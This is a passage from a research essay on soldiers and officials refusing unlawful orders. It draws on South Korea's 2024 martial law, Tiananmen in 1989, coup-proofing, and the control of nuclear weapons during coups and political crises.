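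The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members, or 151, demand it, so Yoon's plan depended on keeping the lawmakers from meeting. He sent special forces by helicopter, but they needed clearance to fly over Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace, refused three times, including once at 10:46, because the people asking would not clearly explain the flight's purpose, according to I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*. The helicopters reached the Assembly more than an hour after the declaration. Meanwhile, about 1,900 police had blocked the entrances, and some lawmakers climbed over the walls, I-CONnect reported in an early account of the night.

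More than 200 soldiers entered the grounds around midnight. Some broke windows to get into the building, where Assembly staff tried to hold them back. Prosecutors allege that Yoon told the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, to get inside quickly because there were not yet enough lawmakers to vote. They also allege that he told Lee Jin-woo, who commanded the troops defending the capital, to "drag out" politicians if necessary (CNA's *South Korea ex-commanders jailed up to 18 years over martial law*). The soldiers did not drag anyone out of the chamber.

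Yoon had also sent forces to the National Election Commission to look for evidence of voting fraud. The Korea Times (2024) reported an opposition lawmaker's claim that counterintelligence officers ordered there had resisted in various ways. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that Yoon told him to help arrest politicians but that he did not. Ryu Hyuk, an official at the justice ministry, resigned that night.

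At about 1 a.m., the 190 lawmakers who had got in voted unanimously to end martial law. Eighteen of them came from Yoon's party, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025). The other 172 votes would have been enough to pass the motion. The troops soon began to withdraw, and the cabinet lifted martial law at 4:30 a.m.

### Who refused, and when

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's refusal, the most famous of the night, is also the most disputed. Cho, who served under Lee, became a national hero for telling his troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge on the way to the Assembly. The defence ministry gave him a medal in September 2025, and the first special counsel to investigate the affair decided not to charge him. But a second special counsel charged him in August 2026 for his part in sending troops to the Assembly, and rejected the idea that he had refused orders, according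 to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*.

The dispute is partly about when Cho acted. The Korean news site 오마이뉴스's *내란특검과 달라진 판단...종합특검이 밝힌 '조성현 진술'* reconstructed the timeline from the trial judgment against Yoon. At 1:04 a.m., a minute after the Assembly's vote, Cho told a unit of 51 soldiers at the bridge that its task was to pull out everyone inside. At 1:20 he told its commander that something was wrong, that a clash with citizens was likely and that the unit should not go in. The soldiers turned back. By 1:40 he had told Lee that he wanted to withdraw because the special forces were leaving, and at 1:47 he ordered all his troops back to base.

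The second special counsel reads this as a retreat after the attempt had already failed. The first argued that Cho, by holding back his own reinforcements, also discouraged the army from sending more special forces, which it was considering despite the vote. Both accounts could be factually correct. An officer who changes sides once the outcome looks clear acts as the threshold model predicts, but he still makes that outcome more certain.

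Senior commanders in South Korea deserve less credit than early accounts gave them. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, which warns that replacing officials with AI would leave nobody to refuse, cites "various commanders" there who refused orders. But in September 2026 a Seoul court convicted five of the most senior commanders. It gave Lee some credit for telling his men to go unarmed, and Park for forbidding tasers and blank ammunition. Yoon had the top commanders on his side, but the court attributed the absence of direct force by Lee's troops to citizens who resisted and to field commanders and soldiers who carried out their task half-heartedly, according to 최 (2026), *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*.

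The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, a week after his party blocked a first attempt by boycotting the vote. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025. The criminal cases are continuing, and appeals may change many of the sentences below.

| Person | Post on the night | Latest sentence over martial law |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | Life |
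| Kim Yong-hyun | Defence minister | 30 years |
| Yeo In-hyung | Head of military counterintelligence | 18 years |
| Han Duck-soo | Prime minister | 15 years |
| Lee Jin-woo | Head of the Capital Defense Command | 15 years |
| Moon Sang-ho | Head of military intelligence | 12 years |
| Kim Hyun-tae | Leader of the troops who broke into the Assembly | 12 years |
| Park An-su | Martial law commander | 10 years |
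| Kwak Jong-keun | Head of the special forces | 9 years |

The Seoul High Court will rule on Yoon's life sentence on 26 January 2027. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, while Yoon maintains that he only meant to warn the opposition, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). A separate seven-year sentence, for bypassing his cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest, became final in July 2026. On 4 December an appeals court also reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23 for sending drones into North Korea to provoke an attack that would justify martial law (The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026)). The drone crews' obedience is relevant to refusal because soldiers find an unlawful order much harder to recognise when the target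 is a foreign enemy.

Amnesty International credits the soldiers' restraint to forty years of holding officials to account. South Korea convicted two former presidents in 1996 for a coup and a massacre, so officers had reason to think d was well above zero. But the generals who obeyed Yoon knew the same history, including that both presidents had been pardoned and released after about two years in custody.

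The new sentences raise d for the next officer who receives such an order. But if a court imprisons an officer who, like Cho, obeyed for an hour and then turned back, others who have already begun to obey will see less reason to stop. Michigan Public (2025) reported that lawmakers have also proposed bills stating that soldiers and officials may disobey unlawful orders. These bills could help people who hesitate to refuse because they don't know whether the law protects them.

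### Beijing, 1989

Chinese officers had many of the same doubts in May 1989, after student protesters had occupied Tiananmen Square for weeks. The best-known refusal came from Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based south of Beijing. A six-hour video of his secret trial appeared online in November 2025, and the advocacy group Human Rights in China has published an English transcript, *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025).

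On 18 May Xu left hospital, where he was being treated for kidney stones, to hear his orders. He was to bring 15,000 armed troops and at least 200 armoured vehicles into the capital by 20 May. Xu told the court he had replied that the protests were a political problem, that the police should be enough, and that the army could wait in the suburbs if the leaders insisted on using it. He said soldiers could not tell whom to fight because good and bad people were mixed together in the crowds. He added that his superiors had appointed him and could also dismiss him. He then telephoned the order to his army's political commissar and said he would not command the operation himself.

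Prosecutors accused Xu of saying that such an order should come from the state and not the Communist Party. He denied this and said he had only suggested that the leadership discuss the decision, and that the National People's Congress, China's legislature, might do so too. The indictment stated that he never offered to carry out the order afterwards. Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, concluded from the video that fellow officers had changed his mind the next day and that he had begun to give instructions. By then Yang Shangkun, who ran the Central Military Commission's daily work, had decided to remove him. A military court sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

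The 38th moved on Beijing without him. On 20 May, crowds blocked it and other units, and the commanders pulled the troops back. The army returned on the night of 3 June with orders to reach the square no matter what, and troops fired on civilians. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) gives estimates of the dead ranging from the hundreds to more than a thousand, and some estimates are higher.

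Like Xu, seven retired generals opposed using the army on the people, and they signed a letter saying so. Xu Feng, who commanded a division of another army, kept his men in the eastern suburbs and pretended that his radio had broken, according to one of his soldiers. Other divisions killed people in the centre, but his did not. A commander's refusal spares the people his own unit would have harmed, but it stops the operation only if the ruler has no other units to send.

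In 1989, China's leaders mobilised between 180,000 and 250,000 troops against the Tiananmen protests, partly because General Xu Qinxian's refusal to lead his troops against the protesters had made them fear a wider revolt. The sixteen days between his refusal and the killing gave them time to replace him, have his fellow officers denounce him and keep soldiers in camps for political instruction. They also disconnected many of the telephones that senior officials used to speak to one another, according to a former party researcher whom Jacobs and Buckley interviewed. Officers who might have joined a refusal had little chance of learning how many others felt the same.

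Yoon had only a few hours, and his soldiers could watch the Assembly's vote on their phones. The vote also made it immediately clear to everyone that the law was against him. In Beijing in 1989, many people hoped for an emergency session of the National People's Congress, but the leadership had the Congress's chairman, Wan Li, land in Shanghai on his way home from abroad, and he declared his support for martial law there. South Korea and China differed in so many other ways that the comparison can't prove which difference mattered most. But it suggests that acting quickly can work against a ruler who attempts something unlawful, since a ruler in a hurry has to use whichever subordinates are already there.

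### Whether defection decides the outcome

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Nonviolent campaigns that won over part of the security forces were 46 times as likely to succeed as those that did not. This is best understood as a ratio of odds. If a campaign's odds without defections were 1 to 2 (33 percent), multiplying them by 46 would give 23 to 1 (96 percent). The largest nonviolent campaigns had about a 60 percent chance of producing such defections.

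It is hard to tell from this how much the defections caused. Soldiers also abandon governments that are already losing, and a huge crowd may both frighten a ruler into leaving and persuade soldiers to change sides. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 strong movements win 90 percent of the time and 50 weak ones win 10 percent of the time. Soldiers defect to 40 of the strong movements and 5 of the weak ones, but the defections don't affect who wins. The movements with defections would still win 81 percent of the time, and the others only 25 percent.

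Defection surely has some effect, because a ruler whose soldiers have left cannot clear a square of protesters. Cases in which soldiers refused before the outcome was clear are better evidence of this than the overall figures. For example, French conscripts ignored the generals' coup in Algiers in 1961, and Soviet officers refused to storm the Russian parliament in 1991.

### Guards who could take over

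A force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and they usually conclude that dangerous enemies make coups more likely, because rulers have to build larger armies in response.

R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev disputed that conclusion in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015). Their model starts from the fact that officers who seize power inherit the government's enemies. After defeating the ruler, they must still defeat the threat that the army was there to meet, and the coup may leave them weaker against it.

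In a simple example, again with invented numbers, loyal officers receive a reward of 1 if the state survives, and officers who take power receive 4 if it does. A coup succeeds half the time. If the threat is mild, the state survives with a chance of 0.95 under the present ruler and 0.9 after a coup. Loyalty is then worth 0.95, and a coup is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 4, or 1.8. If the threat is severe, the chances might be 0.6 and 0.2, which makes loyalty worth 0.6 and a coup only 0.4.

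In the model, rulers can adjust the army's size and pay to keep it loyal, so the danger comes mainly from disagreement about how serious the threat is. A ruler who overestimates an enemy may build a large army and assume that fear of the enemy will keep it loyal, while the generals know that the enemy is weak. This could easily happen with a secret technology, because the service that runs the programme often also supplies the intelligence about what foreign rivals have.

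Many rulers don't trust their army to decide against a coup, so they make one harder to carry out, which is known as coup-proofing. James Quinlivan described the methods in *Coup-Proofing* (1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Rulers fill key posts with relatives or members of their own sect, build a second armed force outside the regular army, and set up several security agencies that spy on everyone, including one another. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein used the Republican Guard to balance the army, then created a Special Republican Guard to watch the Republican Guard. Such rulers deliberately create rival factions so that none can act without another noticing.

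Erica De Bruin, in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), examined security forces in 110 countries and found that coups were less likely to succeed where rulers had built counterweights to the army. But coup attempts were no less common, and a ruler who created a new counterweight faced a higher risk of an attempt in the following year, probably because officers resented losing power and money to it.

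Coup-proofing also weakens an army against foreign enemies. Caitlin Talmadge showed in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that Iraqi units fought poorly against Iran while Saddam promoted officers for loyalty and restricted training and communication between units. They fought much better after 1986, when he relaxed these rules for some of them. Sheena Greitens argued in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) that coup-proofing also leads to more violence against civilians, because competing agencies drawn from a narrow group know less about the population and have reason to outdo one another.

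Rival security forces sometimes fight each other. Omar al-Bashir of Sudan built up a militia, the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself from his own army. In April 2019 its commander joined the generals who overthrew him. Four years later the militia and the army went to war, and the fighting has driven more than ten million people from their homes. The two forces had separate access, since each had its own weapons and needed nobody's permission to use them. A ruler who gives each security agency its own surveillance system so that it can check the others would run a similar risk.

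### Refusal against an elected government

Officials who can block an unlawful order can also block a lawful one, and they may be a faction themselves. Critics of unelected officials often call them a "deep state". The phrase comes from Turkey, where people used it for a network of officers, spies and criminals who acted without the elected government's knowledge.

Many Egyptians concluded that officials had sabotaged Mohamed Morsi, who won the presidency in a free election in 2012. During his year in office, the police often stayed away from work, and petrol and electricity ran short. The army removed him in July 2013, and within days the police were back and the queues for petrol had gone. Aid from Gulf states and mismanagement may explain part of the change.

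The American evidence is milder. In September 2018 an anonymous official, later identified as Miles Taylor of the Department of Homeland Security, wrote in the *New York Times* that he and others were working from within to frustrate parts of President Trump's agenda. James Sherk, who advised Trump on labour policy, collected complaints about officials' resistance in *Tales from the Swamp* (2022), including one that career lawyers had refused to work on a discrimination case against Yale University. His examples come mostly from political appointees, who were themselves involved in the disputes. Still, voters who elected a president to change a policy can fairly object if officials quietly keep the old one, and they cannot vote those officials out.

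Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu tested part of the complaint in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), which matched federal personnel records to voter registrations. About half of career officials were Democrats, and that share changed little from one president to the next. Contracts supervised by officials from the party out of power had more delays and cost overruns. The study found signs of low morale rather than deliberate obstruction, though a president may object to the delays whatever their cause.

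Trump's remedy was to make officials easier to dismiss. In January 2025 he revived an order that removes most job protections from officials who influence policy, about 50,000 people by his personnel office's estimate. Supporters argue that a government is accountable to voters only if its staff answer to elected leaders. But the order makes officials as easy to dismiss for questioning an unlawful policy as for slowing down a lawful one.

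For much of the nineteenth century, new American presidents handed government jobs to their supporters. Congress began to replace that system with competitive examinations in 1883, two years after a disappointed office-seeker shot President Garfield. Carl Dahlström, Victor Lapuente and Jan Teorell compared 52 countries in *The Merit of Meritocratization* (2012) and found less corruption where governments hired officials on merit. A merit system also slows a faction's capture of the government, because a faction that wins an election does not immediately get officials who owe it their jobs.

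Carrying out a policy usually takes many people, which helps officials block unlawful orders without blocking many lawful ones. Suppose an order needs at least eight of ten officials to cooperate. If each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing a lawful order they dislike, they block it about 1 percent of the time. If each has a 60 percent chance of refusing a plainly unlawful order, they block it 99 percent of the time. A single official with the power to stop both orders would block 5 percent of the lawful ones and only 60 percent of the unlawful ones. These figures depend on the officials deciding independently. If they share the same politics, the critics have a point, because the officials may all refuse together over an ordinary disagreement, or all obey together when the unlawful order comes from their own side.

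The sociologist Max Weber held that an official who thinks an order is wrong should say so and, if the superior insists, carry it out as if he agreed with it. That rule suits disputes over tax rates or immigration quotas, which elections can settle, but soldiers who followed it would have entered the Assembly's chamber. A better rule for a democracy is that officials may refuse orders they believe are unlawful, if they do so openly, give their reasons and let a court or legislature decide. Colonel Kim came close to this when he asked what the helicopters were for. Secret obstruction is harder to defend, because nobody can review it and the official may be wrong about the law.

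The rule works only where an independent body can hear the dispute. Xu Qinxian mentioned that the legislature might discuss his orders, and prosecutors used the remark against him. In that system, Xu Feng could probably do no more for the people in his division's path than pretend that the radio had broken.

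## Who held nuclear weapons during coups and political crises

Closing off South Korea's National Assembly took about 1,900 police and hundreds of soldiers, and many of them had time to wonder whether they should be there. Firing a nuclear missile takes far fewer people, and they train to do it within minutes of an order. States with nuclear weapons therefore must decide in advance whom to trust with them. They have been making that decision since 1945, including during several coups and disputed successions. This history offers the longest test of the argument that a technology's danger depends on which faction controls it.

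### The always/never problem

Nuclear weapons must work on every lawful order and never without one. The political scientist Peter Feaver, whose *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) is a history of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, named this the always/never problem. The two aims conflict. A government that fears a surprise attack spreads its weapons out, keeps them ready and lets more people fire them, so that killing a few leaders cannot prevent retaliation. If it instead fears theft or mutiny, it keeps its weapons together under lock and gives few people the codes. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, by Feaver and Geers, adds a third aim, that civilians should control nuclear weapons much more tightly than ordinary ones.

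American civilians had only loose control over nuclear weapons at first. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) showed that the order to bomb Hiroshima went out with the approval of the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff, and that President Truman mostly let existing plans run. On 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bomb, the chief of staff wrote that nobody was to drop a third bomb on Japan without the president's express authority. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then transferred the weapons from the army to a commission of five civilians appointed by the president. When the defence secretary asked for them back in 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman refused because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The bombs had no locks at the time, so anyone who had one could use it.

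That September the National Security Council made it formal policy that the president alone decides on nuclear use. The rule was first meant to restrain generals, but as the Soviet arsenal grew, presidents gave most of the finished weapons to the armed forces, and other safeguards had to replace civilian custody. One is the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to handle a weapon or take a step towards launching it without a second qualified person. Another is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. The United States developed it after a congressional committee found in 1960 that a single 18-year-old sentry with a carbine was guarding American nuclear weapons in Europe, as Bruno Tertrais recounts in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, a volume he edited with Henry Sokolski (2013). Even so, the air force reportedly used launch procedures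 that bypassed the normal codes on its long-range missiles until 1977. British submarine captains can still fire without a code from outside the submarine.

Presidents also delegated authority to use nuclear weapons. In 1956 Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use them against attacking bombers, and in 1959 he let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. From 1957 standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if nobody had established which of them was responsible. President Johnson changed those orders in 1968. Knight-Boyle traced the last known delegation to 1992, though Feaver and Geers cautioned that the public record does not show whether any remains. Feaver and Geers also identified a weakness in delegation. Because it has to work when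 nobody can reach the president, a commander who has it must be able to issue an order that looks genuine to everyone below, whether or not the agreed conditions apply.

Each arrangement protects against one group by trusting another.

| Arrangement | Whom it stops | Whom it empowers |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian custody | Officers who would use a weapon without orders | The leader who appoints the custodians |
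| Two-person rule | A lone insider | Colleagues who agree to act together |
| Coded locks | Thieves and units that have a weapon but not its code | Whoever issues the codes |
| Delegation to commanders | Anyone who hopes to disarm the state by killing or isolating its leader | The commanders |
| Sole presidential authority | Generals who want a nuclear war | The president, and anyone who can control the president |

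### The French bomb in Algeria, April 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. At Reggan, in the Sahara, technicians were preparing France's fourth nuclear test. They had recently postponed it until 1 May because the device was not ready. Within a day or so of the coup, the government in Paris ordered them to carry out the test on or after 24 April.

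The rebel general Maurice Challe telephoned General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test group and knew him from the air force. According to the memoirs of Yves Rocard, one of the programme's leading scientists, Challe asked Thiry not to set off his little bomb but to "keep it for us, it will always be useful". Thiry gave a vague answer and seems to have hesitated for about a day. The base reported partly to Paris and partly to the commander of the Sahara region, who had sided with the rebels. The base commander did not trust the armoured troops who had come for an exercise, so he kept them out in the desert. When it was time to move the device to the test tower, a heavily guarded convoy drove there empty while an engineer carried the bomb's core in his small Citroën.

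The device exploded at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April. The generals had given up about four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggan knew it. The yield was around one kiloton, but the scientists had expected at least six.

Accounts differ on why France hurried to fire the device. Early ones held that France destroyed the bomb to keep it from the rebels, while the terrorism expert Brian Jenkins later concluded that the whole story was a myth. Tertrais, who studied the memoirs and interviewed survivors, took a position between the two. De Gaulle's aides remembered that he wanted to show the rebels and the world who was in charge. If he had mainly feared a theft, he would have ordered the device destroyed at once. But people at the base did fear a theft, which helped persuade Thiry to fire in bad weather.

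The rebels could hardly have used the device as a weapon. Only machinery in the test tower, about 50 kilometres from the stores, could assemble it, and it was too awkward to carry off and detonate elsewhere. They could still have bargained with it or announced that they had it. The remoteness of the site and the rebels' other problems did much to prevent that, but so did Thiry's decision to obey Paris, which was not certain in advance.

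### China, 1966 to 1969

Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, less than two years after China's first nuclear test, and its factional conflict soon spread to the weapons programme. Engineers at the main weapons plant in Qinghai province split into rival camps that September. In October the new missile force fired a missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead across populated parts of western China. Mark Stokes, in his chapter on China in the Sokolski and Tertrais volume, noted that some people took this for an unauthorised test. That seems doubtful, because Nie Rongzhen, the head of the weapons programme, went to supervise it himself. Nie admitted that the consequences of a failure would have been "too ghastly to contemplate".

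Over the following winter a group of radicals led by Mao's nephew set out to occupy nuclear facilities, and Nie had them intercepted. The commander in Xinjiang threatened to seize the nuclear test site there unless Mao restrained the Red Guards, the young militants who were attacking officials. In February 1967 soldiers in the capital of Qinghai stormed a newspaper building that radicals had taken over and killed 169 civilians. Prime Minister Zhou Enlai then put the province and its weapons plant under martial law. China tested its first hydrogen bomb three months later.

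The 1969 alert came after border clashes with the Soviet Union. On 18 October Lin Biao, the defence minister and Mao's chosen successor, ordered the armed forces onto higher alert, apparently without asking Mao first. Stokes wrote that Mao was furious and saw the order as close to a coup, and he suggested that Mao may have feared a bid for the nuclear weapons. The evidence for this is thin. Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun argued in *The Tragedy of Lin Biao* (1996) that Lin was no plotter and mostly tried to follow Mao's wishes. Lin died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country, without having given his own account.

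No Chinese faction is known to have taken a warhead. The army imposed order by force, and an organisation separate from the missile units kept the warheads. After 1967 this organisation began moving the main store to tunnels in the Qinling mountains, perhaps to get it away from the unrest, though fear of a Soviet strike would also explain the move. When Stokes described the system in 2013, the warheads' keepers still answered to the Central Military Commission, and missile bases held only a few warheads at a time. This made theft by a rebellious unit difficult, but it placed great trust in the commission, which recent purges have reduced to Xi Jinping and one general. The system also suited a small arsenal. China will probably have a thousand weapons by 2030, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, and keeping more of them ready to fire would mean giving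 more people custody of them.

### The Soviet codes, August 1991

In August 1991 the people who were supposed to protect the Soviet president's control of nuclear weapons took it from him. The leaders of the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev included Vladimir Kryuchkov, chairman of the KGB, and Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister. The KGB supplied Gorbachev's bodyguards and ran his telephones. On the afternoon of 18 August it cut his holiday house in Crimea off from the outside world. The officers who carried his Cheget, a briefcase for authorising a nuclear launch, also lost contact, and the next day the defence ministry had the case brought to Moscow. Gorbachev was without it for about 73 hours.

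Yazov and the chief of the general staff had the other two Chegets. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet diplomat, explained in his chapter of the same volume that when the president's case went silent, the system treated him as unreachable and gave the other two cases more authority. On the morning of 19 August, someone used that authority to put nuclear forces on high alert. At an airfield near Khabarovsk, in the Far East, ground crews loaded nuclear bombs onto strike aircraft, and the airmen received sealed envelopes with arming codes and targets. The highest alert there lasted an hour. The head of the air force openly opposed the coup, but the order bypassed him.

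Nobody outside the Russian system knows whether the plotters could have launched an attack of their own accord. Sokov believed they could have ordered retaliation if the warning network had reported incoming missiles, but he left open whether they could have fired first. In another chapter, Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan thought it plausible that they could have. Accounts also differ about who resisted the plotters. In one account, the chiefs of the three strategic services agreed to cut the plotters out of the command network, and the commander of the missile forces sent his mobile missiles back to base to reassure Washington. In another, he recalled them to keep a closer eye on the crews.

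The coup collapsed in three days, and its leaders probably raised the alert only to warn the West not to interfere. But the safeguards had failed together. By Sokov's count, the cooperation of three officials was enough to remove the president from the chain of command. The government took the bodyguards away from the KGB that September, and Boris Yeltsin made government communications a separate agency in December. But when Yeltsin had a heart attack in 1995, his security chief reportedly remarked that whoever has the button has the power, and illegally took his Cheget.

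### Pakistan's generals and the Kargil war

In Pakistan, a civilian president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, started the weapons programme in 1972 and kept the generals out of its decisions. They gained control of it when they overthrew him in 1977. Civilian rule returned in 1988, but civilians did not fully regain control of the programme. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani officer, wrote in the volume's chapter on Pakistan that the president handed the secret files to the army chief in 1993 because he did not trust the incoming interim government. Bhutto's daughter Benazir, who was twice prime minister, complained that the president and the army had withheld information from her. The army chief from her first term replied that the leading scientists had briefed her fully.

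In the winter of 1998, a few months after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif still had legal authority over Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and army headquarters ran the programme. A handful of generals under the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, then sent troops across the line that divides Kashmir, into the mountains above the Indian town of Kargil. India discovered them in May 1999, and the two armies fought until July.

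Sharif says the generals did not tell him what they were doing, while Musharraf insisted that they had. It is even less clear whether the army was preparing to use nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to President Clinton, wrote in 2002 that Clinton asked Sharif on 4 July whether he knew that his army was preparing its nuclear missiles, and that Sharif seemed taken aback. Musharraf denied this in his memoirs, arguing that Pakistan could not yet deliver a nuclear weapon. The American intelligence behind Riedel's account remains secret.

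The war ended mainly because of outside pressure. Clinton refused to take Pakistan's side, India kept its troops on its own side of the Line of Control, and Sharif agreed to a withdrawal that the army then carried out. In October, Sharif tried to dismiss Musharraf, and the army overthrew him. Khan argued that control of the arsenal remained secure throughout, as it had in earlier changes of government, mainly because the country broadly agreed on its nuclear policy. That may be right about custody, but it is less reassuring about use, because the faction in charge of the weapons had just started a war that the elected government may not have approved. The army had also failed to stop the scientist A. Q. Khan from selling nuclear technology abroad.

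### Washington in 1974 and 2021

In two American episodes, officials worried about the president himself. Richard Nixon was drinking heavily and facing impeachment in the summer of 1974, yet he kept sole authority over nuclear weapons until he resigned, according to an *Atlantic* article carried by Magzter. Soon after he left, newspapers reported that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had taken steps to ensure that no unusual White House order reached the troops without his knowledge. In later versions of the story, he told commanders to check any nuclear order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. No written instruction has been found, and it is unclear whether Schlesinger was mainly worried about missiles or about troops who might keep Nixon in office. Nixon gave no such order, so it is unknown whether the commanders would have called Schlesinger first.

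The second episode is better documented. On 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to ask what would stop an unstable president from launching nuclear weapons. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in *Peril* (2021) that Milley then gathered the senior officers of the Pentagon's command centre, went over the launch procedure and told them he had to be part of it. That day he also called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States would not attack.

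Milley's critics, including Trump, accused him of taking power that belonged to the president. Milley replied in a memorandum to Congress, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, that he was in the chain of communication but not the chain of command. He wrote that he would join the conference that checks whether an order is genuine and makes sure the president is fully informed. By his account, he only reminded people of the rules. But an officer who insists on joining the conference can also slow it down, and Pelosi's question suggests that she hoped he would.

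An informal veto is a poor safeguard, though Schlesinger and Milley may both have been right to worry. It depends on who holds the post, and the next president can appoint someone more compliant. It could also obstruct a lawful order from a sane president, and the public might not find out for years.

### How much the record proves

No faction has ever used a nuclear weapon or is known to have stolen a working one, but this is only limited evidence that the risk is low. If each of these six crises had carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear use, there would still have been a 53 percent chance that all six passed without it. If the risk had been 1 percent per crisis, that chance would have been 94 percent. The record is less than twice as likely under the smaller risk, so it does little to show which figure is closer to the truth.

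Tertrais found that four of the nine states that had built nuclear weapons (China, France, Pakistan and the Soviet Union) had gone through political upheavals that affected the weapons' security or control. In 2013 he warned against relying on luck for another sixty years. Tertrais (2017), in *On the brink*, was more reassuring. He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant", because the people in charge had nearly always been careful.

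A near miss can support either view, because something went wrong but no harm followed. Pauly and Sagan suggested asking how many more things would have had to go wrong, whether planning or luck prevented the harm, and whether anyone fixed the problem afterwards. The French device does fairly well on the first question, because the rebels would still have had to capture it and then rebuild it. Moscow in 1991 does badly on the first two, because nobody had planned for the defence minister to be a plotter, and the plotters' intentions mattered more than the system's limits. The American episodes do worst on the third, because Congress changed nothing about launch authority after either.

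Sagan has a broader reason to distrust the clean record. He argued that organisations look after nuclear weapons, and that organisations do not behave like one sensible person. He was replying to Waltz, who trusted fear of retaliation to make any nuclear government careful. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan found a long series of mishaps in American records. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and set off an alarm linked to other bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the alarm for war instead, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed interceptors.

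Sagan argued that such accidents are hard to prevent because the parts of a complex system interact in unforeseen ways, and because officers whose careers depend on a good record have reason to hide mistakes. Military services also prefer offensive plans and weapons that are ready to fire, and these preferences shape what happens if civilians don't supervise the services closely. Extra safeguards can add to the danger. If one guard in a thousand would help a thief, a force of 100 guards has almost a 10 percent chance of including one. Sagan expected new nuclear states to do worse than the United States, since many have less money for safety devices and their armies have more political power.

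Both men can find support in these episodes. None of the plotters is known to have wanted to fire a weapon. The Soviet plotters used theirs to deter interference, as Waltz would have expected, and the French plotters seem to have treated the bomb as an afterthought. But fear of retaliation does not protect a bomb in the back of a Citroën, or stop a general from ordering an alert that the other side might misread. In his chapter in the 2013 volume, Feaver found that the Soviet and French cases gave more support to the pessimists than to the optimists, and thought China's could support either side. He also noticed that in every country control of the weapons became a sign of who was in charge. This gives factions a reason to fight over the weapons even if they have no intention of using them.

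Deterrence probably explains why no faction has used a nuclear weapon on purpose, while the risk of theft or accident depended more on how each organisation worked and who was in command at the time.

### Whether citizens can control the weapons

Even if every safeguard works, very few people make the decisions about nuclear weapons. Robert Dahl, an American theorist of democracy, argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that citizens had lost control of these decisions to a small group of officials and experts, whom he compared to the guardians who rule in Plato's *Republic*. He thought citizens had not really delegated the decisions to their leaders, because delegation implies being able to follow what the leaders do and correct it.

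Dahl disputed the usual defence of guardians, that the subject is too technical for everybody else. He argued that the most important nuclear questions are only partly technical. Physicists can estimate how many people a strike would kill, but they have no special knowledge of whether the deaths would be justified, or how much risk of war a country should accept for the sake of its allies. Dahl did not think ordinary voters were ready to decide such questions either. One remedy he suggested was to choose citizens at random, give them time and expert help, and have them advise the government. Such a group could never rule on a launch, but it could examine which targets are acceptable or whether to use nuclear weapons first, which governments decide years in advance.

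Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, went further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), arguing that nuclear weapons are incompatible with the American constitution, which requires Congress to declare war and large numbers of people to agree to fight it. She based the second requirement on the right to bear arms, which she read as a way of spreading military power through the population. Soldiers can stop a conventional war if enough of them refuse to fight, but a president could kill millions with the help of a few launch crews. Scarry concluded that a country must choose between nuclear weapons and democracy, and should get rid of the weapons.

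Her account of the second brake is persuasive and fits what happened on the night South Korea's president declared martial law. Her legal argument is weaker. Few lawyers read the right to bear arms as she does, and elected Congresses have paid for nuclear weapons every year since the 1940s. Abolition would also have to bind other countries, or democracies would give up their weapons while other states kept theirs. Dahl's question is easier to act on because it concerns which nuclear decisions can wait for other people's consent.

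### The current debate over sole authority

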